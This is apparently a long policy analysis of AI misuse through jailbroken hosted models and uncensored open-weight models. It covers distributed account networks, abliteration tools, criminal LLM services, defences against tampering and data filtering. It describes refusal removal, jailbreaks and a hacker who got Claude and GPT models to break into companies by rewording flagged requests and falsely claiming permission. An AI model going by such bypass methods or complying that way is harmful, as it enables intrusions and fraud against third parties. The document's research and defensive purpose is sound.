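Per-account rate limits can fail when a campaign spreads its requests across many accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged about six requests per day, fewer than many ordinary users send. Any limit low enough to catch this would have been intolerable to paying customers, so analysts had to notice that the accounts were connected.

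Resellers organise thousands of accounts for their customers, which very few individuals could do themselves. People who publish uncensored models similarly spare others the work of removing refusals. The orthopoxvirus applicant only needed to be one of the reseller's customers.

Attackers with stolen credentials don't have to sign up. The data thieves who used a victim's access key for about three weeks appeared to be a legitimate business, and an identity check on that account would have confirmed the victim's identity.

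Restrictions on one model can also push people towards another. Staff at Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, tried to collect answers on cybersecurity from Fable 5, Anthropic's best model. They gave up because of its safeguards and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, both of which they had judged easier targets. The rocket developers in Yemen had built simulation software that ran offline, so Anthropic's ban set them back less than it might have.

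Money, time and skill all help people get around these controls, and the people who have them were already the most likely to be dangerous. The controls are probably most effective against people who act alone and use their own name and payment card. To evade the controls, they would have to learn how to hide their identity or find a reseller they trust with their plans.

### The burden on everyone else

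Legitimate users face the same obstacles and usually don't know how to get around them. The June suspension cut off all Fable 5 users because of one report about one technique, and the patch that ended the suspension interrupted more programmers.

Biologists had a harder time, because at launch Fable 5 diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic chose this so that people in other fields could have the model weeks or months sooner. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected at once. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. People could then ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. But Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology,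 toxicology and the design of molecules, so it remained unsuitable for professional drug development two months after its launch.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes that check who applicants are and give approved life scientists and security teams models with fewer restrictions. Checking identity makes sense if, as Anthropic argues, the text of an expert's request often can't show whether the purpose is harmful. But the programmes favour people at established institutions, and a well-connected researcher with bad intentions might pass. The chikungunya applicants and the bird flu researcher also worked in credible institutional settings.

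Storing conversations is a drawback for businesses with confidential data, and some objected to the 30-day rule. In September, Anthropic announced a different system, in which the customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage and Anthropic runs the software that searches them for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of Wells Fargo, an American bank, in support. Until this system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention. For those customers, the company has for now given up the later review that in June it had called part of the model's defences.

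### Checks from outside

Nearly everything known about these measures comes from the companies that run them, and the evidence in this section comes mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic publishes more than most, so its failures are easier to find. It also chose which cases to include, and describes them as the most notable and novel rather than typical. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, for example, relies on Anthropic's own report.

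Outsiders have confirmed some of what Anthropic reported. In July 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published their own account of a method for stealing data through hotel wifi that Anthropic had seen a Russian espionage group use. This makes it more likely that Anthropic understood what the group was doing, but doesn't show that a ban slowed the group down. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier was added and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

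Independent researchers have also compared companies' defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports running several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against leading models and finding no universal jailbreak for the two strongest. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A company in that position can't rely on patching jailbreaks one at a time, because an attacker who loses one has many others to try. The AI Frontiers article also argues that unless outside researchers get better ways to report jailbreaks, companies will patch fewer of them before somebody misuses them. Anthropic opened a programme for such reports when Fable 5 returned.

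These tests measure whether an attack gets through the safeguards. To test the monitoring, an outside team would have to run a long forbidden task through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who review accounts, and record how much of the task it completed before the company closed them.

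## Which route do people who intend harm take?

Uncensored models are easy to count because people publish them openly. Criminals who use them or jailbreak hosted models mostly stay hidden, so the evidence on supply is much better than on misuse.

### The supply of uncensored models

People who alter a model and want to share it usually put it on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models. By May 2026 the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. One free tool may account for much of the growth. Its author told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and had downloaded those models 13 million times, as the Irish Times reports. (The newspaper used the same tool in its ten-minute test.)

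Two academic studies looked beyond abliteration. In one, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay", and had found 8,608 sets of model files by September 2025. He gave 20 of these models 50 unsafe requests each. The models complied with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models, so the labels are a fairly good guide to whether a model will comply.

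Many people who publish models describe them poorly, so Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used more than labels to find uncensored models. They recorded which older models and training data each model came from, then trained a program to infer from that record whether it was uncensored. The program picked out 11,598 uncensored models by July 2025. The 84 that the researchers tested answered 69% of harmful requests.

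That total overstates the choice because about three-quarters of the models are compressed copies of other uncensored models. The total also includes models that never had refusals to remove. The most popular, with almost 20 million downloads, is a general-purpose model that the French company Mistral released without safeguards.

Fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by about three to one in that study, excluding compressed copies. According to WXXI News, later research by NCITE, an American counter-terrorism research consortium, found that abliterated models had come to outnumber fine-tuned ones. The two counts used different methods, but the change is consistent with the arrival of tools that need no training data.

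### Why downloads do not count users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models he found, but Hugging Face does not publish how many people made them. The count can overstate the number of users, because someone who rents a new cloud computer every day may download the same model each time, and someone who compares five versions adds five downloads. It can also understate the number of users, because one download can serve thousands of people through a website, and people can share copies without going back to Hugging Face.

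The figure is also less striking when compared with ordinary use of the site. One unaltered Qwen model, small enough to run on a home computer, had 38.4 million downloads.

Most people who download an uncensored model probably don't intend to commit a crime with it. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for intended uses. About 30% mentioned role-play with sexual or other adult themes, while fewer than 4% mentioned offensive cybersecurity, which includes legitimate testing of a company's defences. The team also found 229 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that ran on uncensored models. Most had harmless purposes, such as processing documents or powering a voice assistant. The researchers classed only 14 as malicious, all of which were for role-play or storytelling with adult or offensive content. One imitated Hitler and answered nearly all of the researchers' prompts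 about him and about racial hatred.

People also report professional uses. The head of Alice, a company that tests AI safeguards, told NPR, which produced the WXXI News article, that uncensored models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. A scientist at NCITE said police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. Other users are tired of models that refuse innocent questions. Still others, including the tool's author, object on principle to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask.

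The download totals would look much the same whether a thousand of these people meant harm or a hundred thousand did.

### Paid access to uncensored models

Until recently, people who wanted a large uncensored model usually had to find the hardware to run it. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 offered on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies.

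In 2026 a company called Abliteration.ai began selling access to open-weight models with their refusals removed, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Customers use a web browser or an API, so they don't need a GPU or any knowledge of how to alter a model. One of the models is a version of GLM-5.3, whose predecessor was much too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

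The company says its service is for offensive security work, testing AI agents and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Its co-founder argues that defenders need to reproduce what criminals do. Some security companies agree, while others prefer to fine-tune models themselves. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, expects people to use such models for harm. Customers can add their own filter, and the company says it is working on preventing violence. But it had no robust identity checks when SC Media wrote about it.

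A service like this lacks some of the advantages that a local copy offers a criminal. Every request passes through a company's servers, so the company could keep records, close accounts or hand evidence to the police. The company alone decides whether to do so, and the developer who trained the original model has no say. A criminal with little skill and no powerful computer may still find the service worth the loss of privacy.

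### What criminals were selling in 2023

The most direct evidence of which route criminals chose is now three years old. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They found 14 AI products for sale for writing malware, phishing emails or scam websites, which they call malicious LLM applications.

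They obtained nine of the services, most of them by purchase. (Three other sellers took payment but delivered nothing.) To find out which model each service used, they read its source code, watched its network traffic or compared its answers with those of known models.

| Model behind the service | Services | Still working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, hosted by OpenAI | 3 | 1 |
| Older models hosted by OpenAI | 3 | 0 |
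| An uncensored open-weight model | 1 | 1 |
| Not identified; the service relied on jailbreak prompts | 2 | 2 |

Six of the seven services with a known model therefore ran on OpenAI's servers, but the researchers found signs of a jailbreak in only two of them. Three others used older OpenAI models and didn't need a jailbreak, because those models would write malware if asked. Lin and colleagues call these older models "uncensored", so a reader could mistake them for downloadable models. The researchers found no jailbreak in the sixth service, which performed badly at every task.

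All three services built on the older models stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024, though OpenAI did not retire them to stop criminals. A retirement could not have disabled the service that ran on an open-weight model. Two of the GPT-3.5 services disappeared because their websites shut down.

The researchers also found 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. Of these, 196 used hosted models, mostly GPT-3.5, and two used an uncensored open-weight model. This is little evidence that people prefer jailbreaking, because the sample was almost certain to favor hosted models. Publishing a chatbot on these sites took little more than a written prompt, and people running a model locally would not have appeared there.

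Still, criminals in 2023 had good reasons to choose hosted models. They didn't have to pay for GPUs, and other people had already published hundreds of jailbreaks. In the study's tests, OpenAI's older models also wrote better malicious code and phishing messages than the two uncensored open-weight models did.

The risk of losing access was also small. The researchers told both websites about the projects in autumn 2023. In March 2024, 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

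The sale of a service doesn't prove that anybody used it to commit a crime. WormGPT, one of the best-known services, took in about $28,000 in less than two months, but some of its buyers complained that they received nothing. The researchers searched VirusTotal, a large database of suspicious files, for malware written by the nine services they sampled and found none. They also compared the services' phishing emails and websites with real ones and found no close matches. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a different request would have produced different text.

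### Services built on uncensored models by 2025

Two years later, many online services ran on uncensored open-weight models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues started with 853 web applications that seemed to offer uncensored AI. Of the 65 whose models they identified, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model.

Of these 52 applications, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The researchers count both as malicious, so their total reflects demand for adult content more than crime in the usual sense. The total also doesn't show that service operators had moved away from hosted models since 2023, because the researchers found the applications by searching for words like "uncensored". That search could have missed applications that jailbroke a hosted model without advertising it.

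Seventy-one percent of the applications also let customers choose a closed model or one that still had its refusals. Even businesses that advertise uncensored AI apparently find that customers want other models too, probably because those models are better at tasks that don't trigger a refusal.

The researchers then searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty advertised an application. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the commercial criminal services, and some shared scripts. These twelve are among the few pieces of direct evidence that people on criminal forums want to run models themselves. The search can't show how common this is, because it would have missed discussions of jailbreaking ChatGPT.

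Sellers' claims about their products are also unreliable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* repeats reports that a service called EscapeGPT used an early open-weight model, but the *Malla* team had tested EscapeGPT and concluded that it was GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak. A seller who describes a product as a custom-built criminal AI can charge more than one who admits to reselling a chatbot that the customer could use directly.

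### Fraud and malware

A fraudster mostly needs fluent text, which even a small model can write, so the better abilities of hosted models may not matter much. Criminals seem to use whichever models are available. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended the abliteration tool from the ten-minute test. Hosted models are also used for deception, as in Anthropic's case of the dating apps full of invented people.

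It is less clear how much either route helped fraudsters at first. Lin, Liao and colleagues showed 83 people a mixture of genuine emails, older phishing emails and phishing emails written by the 2023 services. The participants recognised 78% of the AI-written phishing emails and 69% of the older ones. Many of the AI-written emails were recognisable because they urgently demanded account details. The test left out senders' addresses, which people often use to spot a fake, and current models on both routes write much better.

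Writing malware requires a more capable model than fraud does. The 2023 services produced 22 programs that were meant to exploit two known software flaws and whose code compiled, meaning a computer could turn it into a runnable program. None of them worked when the researchers ran them against the vulnerable software, and some only printed a description of the flaw. An attacker with a hard technical task therefore has more reason than a fraudster to put up with a hosted model's safeguards. Anthropic's cases include attackers who did so, such as the Iranian operator who built spyware with Claude despite frequent refusals.

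An attacker can also combine the two routes. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which a team made ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The team used an uncensored model to write a basic version, which a better model would have refused to do, and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. If criminals work this way, an uncensored model can be useful to them even when it is much weaker than a hosted one.

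### Sexual abuse material

Local models probably matter most for sexual images. Image generators usually have far fewer parameters than language models, so they run more easily on home computers. Sokhansanj excluded them from his study partly for this reason, noting that people alter them and run them locally much more often than they do language models. He adds that people routinely use them to make pornography and fraudulent deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people).

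The usual advantage of a hosted model is also smaller here, because somebody who wants an image can judge the result by looking at it and doesn't need a model that can carry out a long plan. Offenders also have an unusually strong reason to keep requests away from a company's servers, since possessing sexual images of children is a serious crime in many countries. Some offenders use hosted models anyway. WXXI News notes that people have made deepfake sexual abuse images of children with popular chatbots, despite their safeguards.

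With text, some people accept the risk of using someone else's service even for conversations they would want to hide. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes Muah.AI, an erotic role-play site with more than 14,000 active users. Its basic models were two renamed uncensored open-weight models. The site has reportedly hosted role-play scenarios involving child sexual abuse. It forbids these scenarios and has begun to remove them, but some users have disguised them to get around the rules. These users could have downloaded the same models and used them privately. They may not have known how, or may have valued the site's ready-made characters and voice calls more than secrecy.

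Muah.AI offered uncensored open-weight models with its cheaper subscriptions, and customers who paid for more expensive ones also got access to GPT-4, a hosted model.

### Planned violence

The evidence on violence consists mostly of single incidents. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit cited by WXXI News, a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The claim may have been a boast. Even if it was true, "uncensored" could mean a model on the person's own computer or a public website.

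People have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots that still had their safeguards. Someone planning an attack alone may turn to the chatbot they already use. They may not need a jailbreak for much of the planning, since the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot answered most requests about avoiding detection.

Samuel Hunter, the NCITE scientist, worries more about the encouragement in an uncensored model's answers than about the information. He described altered models that cheerfully praised a plan for a bomb, and said this could push an isolated person further towards violence. A compliance rate doesn't measure that danger, because reluctant and enthusiastic answers count equally.

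### Why local misuse is harder to see

Some companies publicly report the misuse they find on their hosted models, but nobody keeps comparable records for local copies. A local model can run without an internet connection, so investigators usually learn about its use only if they arrest someone and examine their computer, if files leak, or if the user talks about it.

Outsiders can see a little of what people run on their own machines. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used a search engine for internet-connected devices and found 320,102 self-hosted AI services in April 2025. Nearly half used Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. The total includes some general programming tools that may have been unrelated to language models. The search could find these machines because their owners had left them open to the internet,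 often by mistake. It would miss a laptop that accepts no outside connections, and criminals have more reason than most people to block such connections.

This difference in visibility can create an apparent preference where none exists. Suppose that 1,000 offenders use hosted models and another 1,000 use local ones. If companies notice one in ten of the first group, while police and journalists learn of one in a hundred of the second, the public will hear of 100 hosted cases and ten local ones. The general relationship is:

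known hosted cases ÷ known local cases = (hosted offenders ÷ local offenders) × (chance of discovering a hosted offender ÷ chance of discovering a local one)

With these invented rates, an equal number of known cases would mean that offenders using local models outnumbered those using hosted models by ten to one. Nobody knows the real rates, and they probably differ between crimes. For example, police who investigate sexual abuse images often seize computers, so they may discover local models more often than phishing investigators do.

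Studies that start from uncensored models have the opposite bias. Someone who searches Hugging Face for these models, or forums for their names, will find people who use them and miss those who are content with a jailbreak. The sellers in *Malla* are the fairest sample available, because the researchers searched for AI products of any kind before finding out which models were behind them. But they could identify the model behind only seven of those products, and a seller's choice can differ from a user's, since a seller has to serve many customers at once and may care more about cheap computing than about secrecy.

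Some of the groups that Anthropic banned had the skill and money to run open-weight models, yet they used Claude under false identities and came back after losing their accounts. This is good evidence that a hosted model's extra ability matters to some wrongdoers. It does not cover those who had already switched to local models, because they left no accounts to ban.

Uncensored models may also have become a more common choice since 2023. The sellers studied in *Malla* chose their models when uncensored ones were scarce and clearly worse than OpenAI's. Since then, people have published thousands more uncensored models, the models have improved, and companies have strengthened their safeguards against some kinds of misuse. These changes make local copies more attractive, but no comparable study has identified the models used by a newer sample of criminal services.

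## Can developers make refusals harder to remove?

People have been able to publish thousands of uncensored models because removing refusals takes few resources and leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. Some developers who want to release weights try to train refusals that withstand tampering. Others keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals gives users less access to dangerous information.

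Casper and colleagues argue that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous". Even that is hard to achieve. If a defence turned ten minutes of work into a month, most people would give up on altering the model themselves, but they could still download a copy from someone who had done it.

### Training against a simulated attack

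In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced a tamper-resistant training method called TAR. It rewards a model for still refusing after an attack, whereas ordinary safety training rewards it for refusing in its current state. In each round, the training program simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning and measures how far the attacked model has shifted from refusals toward harmful answers. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. A second objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to what it was.

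A later method, SEAM, tries to make an attacker's fine-tuning break the model. It trains the model so that any change that improves its harmful answers makes its other answers worse.

Both methods assume that the attacker will use fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, found that simpler attacks raised success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report nearly the same range in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* and list the results for each defence. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that a small Llama 3.1 model answered before and after the most successful of these attacks.

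| Set of harmful requests | No added defence | TAR | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 86 | 5 → 28 | 2 → 73 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 99 | 4 → 62 | 0 → 96 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 98 | 29 → 38 | 1 → 93 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, though its last figure is doubtful because elsewhere the paper reports 77% for what appears to be one of the same attacks. The test also favored the attacker by counting a request as answered if any of up to 96 altered versions of the model answered it. When the researchers had to choose one version in advance, the attack success rate on BeaverTails fell to 58% against SEAM and 6% against TAR.

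The researchers say the defences failed because the harmful knowledge was in the model all along. An attacker doesn't need to teach the model anything, so a defence against harmful teaching protects less than it seems to. They also found that both defences generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions. TAR isn't secure against fine-tuning either, since earlier researchers had got past it with small adjustments to the attack.

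Kuo and colleagues then built their own defence, ART, which simulates abliteration during training much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Developers can add it to an existing defence, and Kuo and colleagues claim it lowers the success of the simple attacks by 10% to 20%. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, notes that between 49% and 68% of attempts using variants of abliteration still succeeded in ART's own evaluation.

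### Hiding, entangling and faking

Abliteration finds the refusal direction by comparing a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. Three defences from 2026 interfere with this procedure at different points.

The first defence hides the refusal direction behind a decoy. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) modified a few parts of the model that contribute little to its answers so that they produce a strong, irrelevant signal whenever a request looks harmful. An attacker who looks for the refusal direction in the usual way, by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, mostly finds the decoy. Deleting it leaves the refusals working. The defence takes about two minutes to compute on one GPU.

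The defence worked very well against standard abliteration. After the attack, a small Llama 3 model answered 1.8% of harmful requests with the defence and 85% without it, and the defended rate stayed under 10% in all six model families tested. A popular automatic tool reached 18% in 200 attempts, compared with 88.7% without the defence. But when the researchers adapted their attack to the defence, the success rate rose to as much as 65%. The best of the older, more compute-intensive defences did slightly better on that test, at 58%.

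In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a method developed at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase that instead retrains the model until harmful and harmless requests produce overlapping activity along the refusal direction. Someone comparing the model's activity on the two kinds of request then finds little difference. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and helpful answers, because otherwise it could easily produce the overlap by losing the ability to tell the requests apart, and then it couldn't refuse the right ones.

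Brugere and colleagues compared their defence, INSEP, with six others, including ART, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit the weights and one that doesn't. INSEP had the best average score. The score counts whether answers make sense as well as whether they are harmful, because an automatic judge will rate gibberish as safe. This benchmark is the closest to an outside test of ART, although it tested ART alone and ART's inventors had proposed it as an addition to other defences. The benchmark didn't include the decoy method, and ranking first doesn't show that INSEP would stop a determined attacker.

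### A model that lies after tampering

Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals. His defence trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers once the refusals are gone.

It isn't obvious that a developer can train a model to behave a certain way only after abliteration, so the researcher first tried it with a harmless behaviour. He trained a Qwen3 model to add a marker phrase to its answers to certain prompts. After ordinary training, the model added the marker to 78% of its answers before abliteration and 0.1% after. When he trained it under simulated abliteration instead, it added the marker to 0.6% of its answers before abliteration and nearly 100% after.

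For the real defence, he replaced the marker with answers to hazardous chemical and biological questions in which one critical element, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, was false. He tested eight models from five families, and seven met his preregistered criteria. After their refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of these models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that the judge considered fatal, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence.

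This defence is designed to exploit a novice's inability to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is already a problem for people who use jailbreaks. A patient attacker can still get some usable answers. Russinovich drew on many answers to the same question and recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on one model, and for considerably more on some others. The defence does nothing against a jailbreak of the unaltered model. It also fails if the attacker can obtain a version from before the defence was added, so it can't protect models that are already public.

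The idea also has a safety problem, because a false step in a chemical procedure may make it dangerous in a different way rather than useless. Russinovich says developers would need much better control over the false content before using the method on a released model. People with legitimate reasons to use an uncensored model would get the same unmarked errors.

All these results come from the defences' inventors. The tests of the decoy method and INSEP also exclude fine-tuning, which reportedly removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals for less than $500. Russinovich tried some kinds of fine-tuning but excluded training on dangerous instructions known to be correct. A developer could combine a defence against abliteration with one against fine-tuning, and ART was designed for this, but the reported gains from combining them are modest.

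### Leaving the knowledge out

According to Casper and colleagues, a model can't reveal what it never learned, and removing knowledge it already has is hard. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, tested filtering the data before training instead. The filter made several passes to look for text related to biological weapons and discard it, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

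The filtering significantly reduced what the models knew about these subjects. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, conclude from this and similar studies that such models resist attempts to teach them harmful behaviour from a few examples. Refusals are not as resistant, since ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The difference makes sense, because a handful of examples can change how willing a model is to answer, but anyone restoring its knowledge of a scientific field would first have to collect a good deal of that knowledge.

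The filter also removed many harmless documents, so a model trained this way may know less about ordinary biology. A developer who misjudges the filter may not find out until the end of a long training run, when the only fix is to start again.

Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. If somebody pastes a scientific paper into a filtered model or connects it to a search engine, the model can explain and apply material that was never in its training data. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss searched the web for this kind of information. The user does have to find the right documents, which is much easier for a biologist than for a novice, so filtering probably protects best against people with the least expertise.

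OpenAI's researchers, however, found a form of data filtering ineffective when they tried it on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer filters the data, but companies rarely publish how much they removed, so their results are hard to compare. Nobody yet knows whether larger models, which may need fewer examples to learn something, require stricter filters. Models can also infer general facts from hints scattered across many documents, and a filter that judges documents one at a time could let all those hints through.

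### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI used filtering on a very large model in October 2026. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and error, while trying to keep its general coding skills. Moonshot also said it aims not to release weights that would advance the "absolute frontier" of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The week before, China's government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware, so the company may also have had legal reasons.

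K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. A similar version without the filtering and other precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody had independently verified these results when Moonshot announced them.

The filtered model, K3.1 Pro, failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, but it was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement in score that it would have made without filtering.

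Other scores suggest the same thing. The table shows, as percentages, Moonshot's figures as published in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. It also includes Constantin's figure for K3 on the internal test and British and American government testers' score for K3 on ExploitBench, a test based on real flaws in the Chrome browser.

| Model | Access | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench |
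|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | 33.3 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open weights | 57.1 | 54.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights | 81.0 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Open weights | 85.7 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Hosted | Not given | 91.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hosted | Not given | 100 |

When the two governments tested K3, the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder. If Moonshot's figure is comparable, its filtered model now does about as well on this benchmark as those hosted models did only months earlier.

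The effect may be small partly because Moonshot filtered so late. K3.1 Pro is K3 with a great deal of further training, so removing data from the later stages could not erase what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. The other likely reason is that Moonshot wanted an excellent programming model. It reported that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents, and a model that can find and fix faults in a complicated program has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

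Moonshot's release rule is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares a new model only with those that already exist. Each release can be more dangerous than the last as long as a competitor's model is already as dangerous. On the internal test, the filtering lowered the Moonshot model's score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it. If "absolute frontier" includes hosted models, the rule would allow releases that are even more dangerous.

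Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, as it had promised. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* says the licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. As with K3, few people own machines that could hold it.

An outside test by Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI followed within a week. They report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the model answered 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and up to 99.4% once they had bypassed its refusals. K3 had helped with cyberattacks without any bypass, so Moonshot had evidently added refusals to K3.1 Pro as well as filtering data. The test measured willingness to help, so it doesn't show whether the filtering reduced the model's hacking skill as much as Moonshot claims.

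It is also unclear how hard it would be to train the lost skill back in. The gap is under ten points on one test, and someone with security data and rented hardware could try to close it. But when OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles, the model's results barely improved, which suggests that they might not succeed quickly.

### The harms that filtering can reach

Filtering training data is most likely to work for biological and chemical weapons, because much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. If a developer filters an open-weight model's data well, somebody who removes its refusals to get help with these weapons will find the model weakest on that subject. A jailbroken hosted model would then have a bigger advantage in biology than on general tests. Casper and colleagues found that the protection lasts when developers filter out a whole field of science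 or engineering, but not when they filter out a niche topic, perhaps because a model can infer a few missing facts from related material.

Filtering a whole field out of the training data also makes the model less useful to the vaccine researchers and toxicologists who work in that field. A company that hosts its model can check who these people are and give them a version with fewer restrictions. If a developer publishes an unfiltered open-weight version for scientists, anyone can download it.

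Hacking is harder to filter, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question because attackers and defenders use the same skills. K3.1 Pro is the largest test of such filtering so far, and its score fell by about a tenth, according to its developer. For cyberattacks, then, the main disadvantage of a local copy is still that open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted ones.

Filtering training data can do very little about fraud, harassment or encouragement to violence. These take fluent writing and a willingness to help, and a model that couldn't write fluently would be useless. Casper and colleagues report that neither filtering out toxic text nor training on data chosen to encourage refusals produces lasting safeguards.

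Even where filtering works, it protects only the filtered model. Someone who finds K3.1 Pro too limited for hacking can download DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test, and someone who wants help with biology can use an older model whose developer never filtered its data.

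## Do weak hosted safeguards mean that unrestricted local copies add little?

Tamper-resistant training and data filtering may slow some people down, but unrestricted copies of capable models are still easy to find. How much danger these copies add depends on what their users could have done without them. The argument that they add little has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can jailbreak hosted models.
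2. Those who want harmful help will take the trouble to do it.
3. Hosted models are more capable than open-weight ones.
4. A weaker local copy therefore gives those people little that they could not already get.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same person doing the same task, but the evidence for them comes from different people and tasks. Expert testers have shown that jailbreaks exist, a sample of criminal services shows what a few sellers chose in 2023, and benchmarks show which models are more capable. None of this is direct evidence of what a novice with a particular crime in mind would do.

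### Who can get past hosted safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested, although its experts needed hours on the best-defended subjects. People with little skill can jailbreak systems on other subjects. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker whose working files reached the security research group OALABS. He was so careless that the files included his full name and evidence that he lived in Addis Ababa.

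He had used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the gaps by looking for weaknesses, writing exploit code and collecting data. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request to sound less aggressive, repeated that he had permission, and got his answer.

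The first premise was clearly true of this man. One case can't show how often it is true, because hackers whom the safeguards stopped would have left no such trail. Both models also came out before Anthropic put much stricter cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5. Uren thinks the hacker succeeded because a criminal's requests look the same as an authorised tester's unless the company knows what the user intends. He doesn't conclude that safeguards are useless.

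Companies have less of this problem in biology, where a novice would have to copy someone else's jailbreak or do work that takes even an expert hours. So the first premise seems true of many people who want help with ordinary hacking, but of far fewer who want help with a biological weapon.

### Who would take the trouble

The second premise is true by definition if "those who want harmful help" means people who will keep trying until they get it, since they will jailbreak a hosted model if they can. But this definition leaves out people who give up after a few refusals, and an uncensored download might help them most.

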